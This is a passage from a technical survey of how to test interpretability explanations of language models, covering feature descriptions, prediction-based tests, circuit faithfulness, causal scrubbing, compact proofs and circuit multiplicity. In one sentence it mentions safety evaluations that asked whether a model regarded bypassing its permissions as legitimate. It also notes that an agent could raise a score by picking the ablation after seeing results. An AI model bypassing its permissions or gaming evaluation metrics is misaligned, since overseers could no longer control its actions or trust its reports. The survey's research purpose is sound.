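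Most features did well, but some with high automated interpretability scores did not. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People compared the new texts with the original examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, against 83% of real activating texts, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. That overstates the result, since 82 of 1,347 is 6%. The true share could be higher, though, because Tian and colleagues excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, mostly rare ones and ones that stopped activating when the text was shortened.

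Detection can miss this problem completely. For example, a feature might activate on one in five texts about watermelons and on nothing else. In a test with 100 activating texts and 100 random ones, the label "watermelons" can score 100%, because every activating text mentions watermelons and almost no random text does. But someone who used the label to predict whether the feature activates on a new text about watermelons would be wrong four times out of five. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive whenever a more specific one such as "algebra" activates. An engineer who monitored a "harmful requests" feature with this defect would miss harmful requests even though the label had scored well.

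### Features known by their effects

For some features, the inputs that activate them don't fully show what they do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation reveals alone.

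One study tested descriptions against outputs by amplifying a feature while the model wrote, then doing the same with two random features. A judge then tried to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description. For one group of features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time using descriptions based on the strongest activations, compared with 33% by chance. Descriptions based on the tokens that a feature promotes raised this to 55% to 57%, and combinations of the two kinds did best on both input and output tests.

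An agent that optimises detection has no reason to find such effects. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this type. For one of them, the human expert's explanation was that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications, which scored 55% on detection. Delphi's explanation described a pattern in the inputs and scored 85.5%.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes three hypotheses for each feature and scores them separately. The first describes what activates the feature. A language model writes texts that fit this hypothesis and near misses that fall just outside it. If A is the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that don't, the Input score is 2AB / (A + B). With A = 0.9 and B = 0.6, the score is 0.72. A hypothesis can pass only if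 A and B are each at least 0.8, so this one would fail. It is too narrow, because the feature also activates on 40% of the near misses.

The second hypothesis describes the feature's effect on the output. DAFI amplifies the feature and records how much each output token becomes more or less likely. The Output score is the share of the total increase that the hypothesis covers, minus a penalty for covered tokens that became less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that amplifying a cat feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. "Words of affection" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Both scores are above the pass mark of 0.5.

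The third hypothesis is that the two are linked, for example that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language. A judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the link, and 4 is a pass.

On 100 features, DAFI averaged an Input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent, SAGE. Its Output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods. On a set of 250 features, the share that passed all three tests rose from 8% for the first drafts to 80% after refinement. The agent received these scores as it worked and returned its best round, so the 80% includes some of the luck and fitting that affected the 45 rephrasings. The result still suggests that a more capable agent with separate feedback on each part can achieve more than the SPAR agent did.

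Among 215 features with good descriptions of both input and output, 29% had the same meaning on both sides. Another 64% linked two different concepts, such as a feature that activates on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The remaining 7% showed no sensible link. One of these activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". DAFI's third test would count this odd pairing against the explanation, even if the measurements are right and the feature does behave this way. The link score therefore partly measures how much sense a feature makes to the judge.

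The Input score and detection miss opposite kinds of error. The Input score tests whether texts that match the description activate the feature, so it correctly fails an insensitive feature. But a description that covers only a small part of what the feature responds to can pass, as long as the near misses don't include the rest. In one case, a public database's examples for a feature consisted mostly of the English word "the". DAFI found that the feature also activates on Italian words such as "nella", and its hypothesis "Italian prepositional articles" got a perfect result on both A and B. Liu and colleagues reasonably present this as a success for their search method, since the database examples did not include those words. But someone who had only that hypothesis would fail to predict the activations on "the". Detection would catch this omission, so an agent needs to test in both directions.

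### Predicting what a whole model will do

The same criterion works for behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system from Anthropic and its fellows programme that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and investigates it by editing prompts. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users. An investigator agent picks out a surprising behaviour and sets a yes-or-no question to determine whether a response shows it. The agent then runs 10 to 15 experiments, each time changing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.

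The language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, not from 2 to 10 as the names suggest. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. These results support the explanation that Gemma relied on the names and did not follow the arithmetic.

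Karvonen and colleagues base the correct answers on the measured effects of the edits rather than on such explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between, where chance could easily decide the answer. The false claims come from edits that the investigator had thought worth trying, so they are not obviously wrong.

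A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and the claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the subject model's activations: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, an activation oracle that answers questions about activations, or a natural-language autoencoder that describes them in free text. Each tool's output counts as an explanation of the behaviour, and its value is its uplift, which is how much better the predictor does with it than with the conversation alone.

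The tools did not improve the predictor's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones, measured as the probability that it rates a random true claim above a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this probability by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after a newer Claude model had spent a night optimising the prompts for each tool.

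The predictor did use the tools' output. For the *randomNum* error, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped. In other cases the output missed the relevant fact or was misleading, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The output almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but both were usually visible in the conversation already. It almost never stated that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

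These tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or a quirk. In those tests, the agent could look for a concept that was active inside the model but absent from the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually an ordinary detail of the prompt, and many other details are active at the same time.

The test is arguably unfair to the tools. Anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead of predicting its effect, and the behaviours are simpler than those that worry safety researchers. The rules also excluded tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues accept these limits but point out that Anthropic uses the same tools in its published safety evaluations to support statements about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing its permissions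 as legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on questions with checkable answers.

An explanation can score well because the reader could have guessed the answer anyway, so the comparison with a predictor who has no explanation is worth copying. In a further check, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

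A predictive score also depends on how good the reader already is at predicting the model. In one study that trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which relied on confident details that were often wrong. The score therefore measures the explanation and the reader together, so an agent should test its explanation on a reader similar to the person who will use it.

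### What accurate predictions leave open

An explanation's score reflects only the inputs used to test it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database had classed as dead because no text in its collection activated them. They wrote new inputs using the tokens that each feature promotes, and 576 of the features activated, often on a single word. The explanation "this feature never activates" would have been correct for every text in the original collection, but it is false for those 576 features.

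An explanation can also make accurate predictions without identifying the mechanism. The explanation of the *randomNum* error predicts the effect of renaming the inputs. Gemma might have recalled a familiar kind of function from the names without doing the arithmetic, or it might have done the arithmetic correctly before the names overrode the result. Renaming the inputs would remove the error in either case, but an engineer repairing the model would have to look in a different place for each.

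Detection, fuzzing and Input scores don't show whether later layers of the model use a feature. To find that out, an agent has to change the feature inside the model.

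## Reproducing behaviour from the explained parts

Amplifying one feature can show that it affects the output. An agent that explains a circuit makes a stronger claim, that a particular set of components produces a behaviour. The usual test is to ablate everything else and measure what percentage of the behaviour remains. Nobody has shown how high that percentage must be for the explanation to count as sufficient.

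### Three criteria

The standard criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. It scores the model on each sentence by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. A logit is the number a language model gives to a possible next token before it turns these numbers into probabilities. GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

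Let F be the average score, M the whole model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Faithfulness is the share of the model's score that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves the sentence's grammar but not which name appears twice. The circuit scored 0.46 lower than the model, so it recovered 87% of the model's score, counting F(∅) as zero.

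Completeness means that the circuit C and the model M still agree when both lose the same components. For every set K of components in the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K. Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary components. For every component v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference, measured by |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

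### A backup head

A hypothetical model shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Its main head raises the score by 3. A backup head does nothing while the main head works, but raises the score by 3 when the main head is off.

| Heads removed | Whole model | Circuit without the backup | Circuit with the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Main | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

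The circuit without the backup is 100% faithful, but it is incomplete, because when the main head is removed, the model still scores 3 and the circuit scores 0. An engineer who trusted this circuit and removed the main head to stop the behaviour would see it continue. The table also shows why the minimality test has to remove other components first. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, so a simpler test would have discarded it as unnecessary.

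GPT-2 Small does have such heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backups to the circuit. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

Checking completeness fully takes a lot of compute, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit's behaviour stayed close to the model's. They then searched for the subset on which the two differed most and found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit, the best known in the field, therefore failed the study's hardest test. It did better on minimality, where every component made a difference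 of at least 1% of the score, though that is a lenient threshold.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit, but tests on random subsets of its heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. An agent that chose between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have kept the worse explanation.

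### Errors that cancel

Faithfulness can also hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose a model scores 3.5 on every prompt, and a circuit scores 4.7 on half of them and 2.3 on the other half. The circuit's average is 3.5, so its faithfulness is 100% if F(∅) is zero. But the circuit is off on every prompt by 1.2, about a third of the model's score. Averaging the sizes of the errors instead of the scores would reveal this.

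Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a similar problem in the Mary-and-John circuit, which matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts. Faithfulness scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Such outliers arise easily when the model's own score on a prompt is near zero, because the formula divides by that score. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

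### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test checks which components matter, but not whether the explanation describes their roles correctly. The 26 heads would recover the same 87% even if Wang and colleagues had mixed up what each group of heads does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that also tests these roles.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a component of the model. For example, a model might receive three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D outputs yes if either check succeeds. The explanation treats component C and the third number as irrelevant.

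If the explanation is right, some replacements should be harmless. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's output on one input should work just as well on the other. C's output can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the model's output and replaces each component's output with one chosen at random from those that the explanation permits. It makes all these replacements in the same run and measures how well the "scrubbed" model performs. If D used the exact size of the first number, performance would drop. Swapping heads within a proposed group to test whether they do the same job relies on the same idea.

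Causal scrubbing suits an agent because the explanation determines which replacements to make, so no person has to design the test. An agent could begin with a vague explanation and make it more specific, rerunning the test at each step.

The usual result is the percentage of loss recovered. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. The baseline is the "shuffled" loss, which comes from pairing the model's outputs with the correct answers to other inputs:

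loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss)

This baseline is generous, because a confident model has a very high loss when the answers are shuffled. Suppose that the shuffled loss is 4.0, the model's loss is 0.1 and the scrubbed model's loss is 1.0. The explanation has then recovered 3.0 / 3.9, or 77%, of the loss. But on yes-or-no questions with even odds, the scrubbed model does worse than giving a probability of 50% every time, which has a loss of only 0.69. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and is mainly useful for comparing explanations.

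A vague explanation also has an unfair advantage because it permits fewer replacements. One that treats the whole model as a single step permits no replacements inside the model, so it recovers 100% of the loss while explaining nothing. Because the loss is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did with the circuit that was off by 1.2. Redwood Research accepts that the method can't eliminate every incorrect explanation. The method can also be impractical for larger models, because the number of paths to test grows exponentially with the number of layers.

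### Statistical tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the criteria into statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often, which under the paper's tolerance means each scores higher on 40% to 60% of prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores still have any statistical relation to the full model's. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing a connection from one of them. Removing one of the circuit's own connections should have a larger effect.

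They applied the tests to six circuits. For two of these, researchers had compiled a known program into a small network, so the right circuit was certain.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming a variable in code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
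| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The only two circuits that passed any test without being compiled came from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, without making them less faithful. Still, both were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. They clearly capture something about how the model does these tasks, even if they don't contain exactly the right connections.

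Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because it means only that the test failed to detect a difference. A circuit that outscores the model on 80 of 100 prompts fails the equivalence test, but one that does so on 8 of 10 passes. Ten prompts are too few to exclude a true rate of 60%. An agent could therefore pass by collecting less data. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often bad circuits pass this way. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the errors, so the circuit that scored 4.7 and 2.3 would pass it with any number of prompts.

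### Proofs as a measure of understanding

All of these tests use a sample of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used explanations to prove that a model reaches a minimum accuracy across all inputs. Running the model on every input would also prove this, without any understanding of the model. Understanding should allow a shorter proof, so they measure an explanation by the length of the proof it makes possible and the accuracy that proof guarantees.

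The experiment used 151 small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), each with a single attention head, trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

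The first shortcut uses the model's structure. Gross and colleagues showed that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For (10, 20, 50, 30), the proof only needs to check inputs made from the largest number (50), the last number (30) and at most one other (10 or 20). This cubic proof still requires checking combinations of three numbers. The shorter, sub-cubic proofs avoid that by also using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The table gives averages over the 151 models, whose true accuracy was 99.92%.

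| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

These guarantees are much harder to obtain than a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues replaced unexplained parts with an average, but a proof has to assume that those parts take the values that most reduce the model's performance. It can count errors as cancelling only if the explanation shows why they do. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely, which is some evidence that the method measures what it should.

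But this pessimism can make a good explanation look bad. The model's attention depends on a product of several matrices, each of which is simple apart from a little noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the noise combined, the guarantee became worthless, though the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise in a network fails to build up. The algebraic trick in the table is a milder case, which doubled the guarantee by handling a sum more carefully. An agent that didn't know the trick would have seemed to understand the same model half as well. So although a high guarantee is strong evidence of understanding, a low one may only reflect a clumsy proof.

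Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation, however a researcher found it. So far, researchers have only produced such proofs for small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the possible reorderings of five objects. Its new explanation gave higher guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same task. The paper also argues that the earlier explanations were incomplete, a kind of conclusion that a faithfulness percentage can't support.

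Proofs are difficult to extend to larger models mainly because people write them by hand, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). It proposes building the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but leaves the formal proof to future work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verification software to find circuits with guarantees that hold across a range of inputs and replacement values, but that software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. For now, an agent studying a large language model has to settle for ablating the parts it hasn't explained and reporting the percentage of the behaviour that the remaining parts reproduce.

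### What percentage is enough

The 87% for the Mary-and-John circuit depends on choices that a reader might not notice. Miller and colleagues list six of them, including which kind of component to ablate, what to replace it with and at which tokens. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Then they varied the choices for this one circuit:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads raised the median to well over 100%, even though this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.
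- Replacing outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average lowered the score.
- So did ablating at every token instead of only at the tokens that the circuit leaves out.
- Sentences that begin "When John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "When Mary and John".

The faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model scores 6 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 4.5 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives a faithfulness of 3.25 / 3.5, or about 93%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher figures for their circuit.

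Miller and colleagues think researchers can standardise the ablation method only in part. If a circuit is described as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. But zero and average values are both valid replacements for the other components, and each sets the circuit a different task. As they put it, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Setting the other components to zero destroys everything they carry, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Setting them to average values preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one.

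Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a compiled network that works out what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes the position and makes the network fail, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't. Earlier researchers had given three automatic search methods lower scores for missing such connections. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the answer key, all three methods found the circuit perfectly. An agent could also score too low if it used a different kind of ablation from the one behind the answer key.

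Redwood Research prefers to replace a module's output with its output on a different input, because zeros and averages can put the model in a state it never normally reaches. The appendix to its write-up describes a model with a backup module that takes over whenever the main one is inactive. Setting the main module's output to its average activates the backup, so the main module looks unimportant. Using its output from a different input passes wrong information to the rest of the model and shows that the module matters. But when Shi and colleagues took replacement values from a similar prompt, removing the whole model appeared to do less damage than removing the Mary-and-John circuit alone. This absurd result disappeared when they used zeros.

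The score also depends on the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits that an automatic method found for variants of the Mary-and-John task, each with only 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found using ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Another, found using sentences with filler text, scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, well above the first circuit. These circuits were poor, so the scores of better ones may vary less. Still, a score is hard to interpret without a description of the inputs.

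No single threshold can be right for all these versions of the score. Even for one version, the studies don't show how a percentage relates to a mistake someone cares about. Wang and colleagues' 87% doesn't measure how often the circuit picks the wrong name, and the whole model always scores 100%, so a high score means little unless the circuit is also small. An agent that can choose the ablation after seeing the results can also raise its score without learning anything, like the agent that tried 45 rephrasings. Researchers could set a more useful target by fixing the inputs, the ablation and the tolerable error on a single prompt before the experiments start, then counting how often the circuit exceeds that error. Whoever plans to use the explanation would still have to decide how much error is tolerable.

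### Assumptions behind the numbers

A circuit could meet such a target and still not cause the behaviour. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often treat a good score as proof of a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed to justify this. For instance, researchers may patch a direction in the model's activity and see the expected change in behaviour. Makelov and others found that patching a direction at right angles to it produced the same change, so the result did not single out the intended direction.

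Lin and Liu list what the usual evidence leaves untested for four methods, including two not yet introduced here, causal abstraction and probing. Causal abstraction explains a network by an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies it (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2025), and the alignment score measures how well the algorithm matches the network. In probing, researchers look for a concept in the model's activations and then ablate what they found.

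| Method | Usual evidence | What it leaves untested | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Patching changes the output | Whether the effect uses only the proposed pathway, and whether the circuit includes every pathway | The effect may travel through dormant or parallel pathways |
| Steering with sparse autoencoder features | Amplifying a feature changes behaviour | Whether the features are the model's own basic units | A feature can have an effect even if it is an arbitrary or divisible unit |
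| Causal abstraction | A high alignment score | Whether the match is genuine | The search for a match can learn a spurious one |
| Probing with ablation | The effect of the ablation | Whether the concept sits in one place and the ablation removed all of it | No effect may mean that the concept is spread out, not absent |

One proposal is that researchers who make a causal claim in a paper should say so in the abstract, name their strategy for supporting it, list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false.

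Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers don't already do this is weaker than it looks. In ten papers that they chose deliberately, a single coder found no section devoted to such assumptions and judged that five papers plainly used a score as a substitute for them. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section. Lin and Liu present this as their firmest result, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only moderately about which papers made the substitution, and the count is 19 or 26 depending on how their disagreements are settled. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the counts are imprecise and don't estimate how common the problem is in the field.

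Their main example is also unfair. They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. They also say that the possibility of parallel pathways was never dealt with, but Wang and colleagues designed the completeness test to check for them, discovered the backup heads, and reported that their circuit failed the test. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the most important assumption, although their paper had no section with the right title.

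The logical point holds however many papers make the mistake. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the required sections could become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions from routine ones. The objection is more serious for an interpretability agent, because a language model can write a plausible list of assumptions without running a single experiment. The requirement to test one of those assumptions is harder to fake. For a circuit, the agent could search for a set of components whose removal makes the circuit and the model disagree, and report the largest disagreement it found. Even if that disagreement were small, a different circuit might pass the same tests.

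## When several explanations pass the same tests

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria, given the evidence that someone could collect. Most tests score one explanation at a time, so they can't show whether it is the only one that passes. An agent deciding whether to stop may have an explanation that has passed every test, but it can't tell from those results whether an incompatible explanation would pass too. Repeating the tests on more data won't help if both explanations keep passing.

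### Two neurons that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes an example small enough to check by hand. In a version with invented labels, a spam filter has one neuron that activates when an email contains a link and another that activates when it mentions a prize. The filter flags an email if either neuron is active. In the test set, every spam email contains a link and mentions a prize, and no ordinary email does either.

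One agent concludes that the filter flags emails that contain links. It sets the prize neuron to zero, and the filter still flags exactly the right emails. The link neuron alone is therefore 100% faithful, and no smaller circuit would work. A second agent concludes, with equally good evidence, that the filter flags emails that mention prizes.

| Email contains | Filter | "It flags links" | "It flags prizes" |
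|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | passes | passes | passes |
| Both | flags | flags | flags |
| Only a link | flags | flags | passes |
| Only a prize | flags | passes | flags |

The test set covers only the first two rows, where the two accounts give the same answers. Neither account is simpler, because the two neurons play identical roles. An agent can still test them by experiment if they predict different results. When it switches on the link neuron for an ordinary email, the filter flags the email, which rules out the account "it flags prizes". Switching on the prize neuron instead rules out the other account. Both accounts would also fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used. For example, removing the link neuron stops the link circuit from working but not the full filter.

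Adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that pass. Asking a narrower question removes experiments, which can only enlarge that set, so an agent can't make its explanation unique that way. In the spam filter, the experiments to add are obvious. A large network may have alternative routes that operate only in some contexts, and then the agent will spend most of its effort finding an experiment that distinguishes two explanations.

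### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) built networks so small that they could try almost every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm could do this by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The team's depth limit allows 56 such formulas.

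Researchers can find a circuit first and then work out what its neurons compute, or they can start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

| Question | Answer in one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit does the task? | 85 circuits make no errors |
| What does a given circuit compute? | About 536 consistent readings per circuit |
| Which algorithm does the network match? | Both of the two that the team tested |
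| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 perfect matches for those two algorithms |

A circuit can have many interpretations, depending on which activations count as "yes". Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are on. It computes "at least one input is on" if any value above 0.5 counts as "yes", and "both inputs are on" if only values above 1.5 count. An interpretation is consistent if the rest of the circuit's logic fits it, and a circuit in a network with spare neurons often has several consistent interpretations.

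The algorithm matches had to pass a stricter causal test. The researchers replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm, such as "at least one", with its value on another input. They made the corresponding replacement in the network and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. All 159 matches passed every time.

The totals are higher than the number of really different explanations. The same algorithm found in two places counts as two explanations, though the network may just do the job twice. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a component that contributes nothing. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

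As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has far more components than these toy networks but also performs far more functions, so the results don't show which effect would be larger. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

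### Searching again in a language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can rerun the search and check whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three models and three tasks. They first measured the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. The fast approximation that most searches use was noisier, and its standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

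The search then keeps or drops each connection based on these noisy scores. The team redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset 100 times and compared the resulting circuits. The average overlap between two circuits (the connections in both as a share of the connections in either) was 56%. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap further. For the task of choosing a later year, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 3 of the 35 distinct connections were in both, an overlap of 8.6%. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one.

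The team tentatively suggests an average overlap of 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. An agent could easily run this check, but stability and identifiability are different properties. Searching with more prompts may be enough to stabilize a circuit, but no amount of data can decide between unidentifiable explanations. Conversely, a search that always tried removing the prize neuron first would find the link circuit in the spam filter every time, so its explanation would be wrong despite an overlap of 100%.

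### Seven choices and one regulatory statement

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of how they work. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who used circuits for this purpose would file the same statement. The test case was the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the objective that guides the search
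- the kind of ablation
- the text that supplies replacement values
- the metric
- the cutoff that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published software. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers. The next, from 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mostly in late layers.

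Mahale proposes that a provider file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it, with a threshold of 80% in the loosest version of the rule. Standardising the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced disagreement only to 59%.

Circuit size accounts for much of the 73%. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections and ignored size in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27%. That figure somewhat understates the problem, because circuits of 5,000 connections or more cover so much of the model that they all produce the same statement. On the other hand, the study gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real analysts would probably stay close to the defaults. The real circuits also did better than random circuits, which produced conflicting statements 42% of the time when compared at a fixed size. Mahale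 studied one model and one task, so the exact rates may not carry over, but a statement that depends this much on the analyst's settings is a poor description of the model.

### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret such differences more hopefully in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia language models a copying task. Each model sees five words, followed by a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. They searched for a circuit three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

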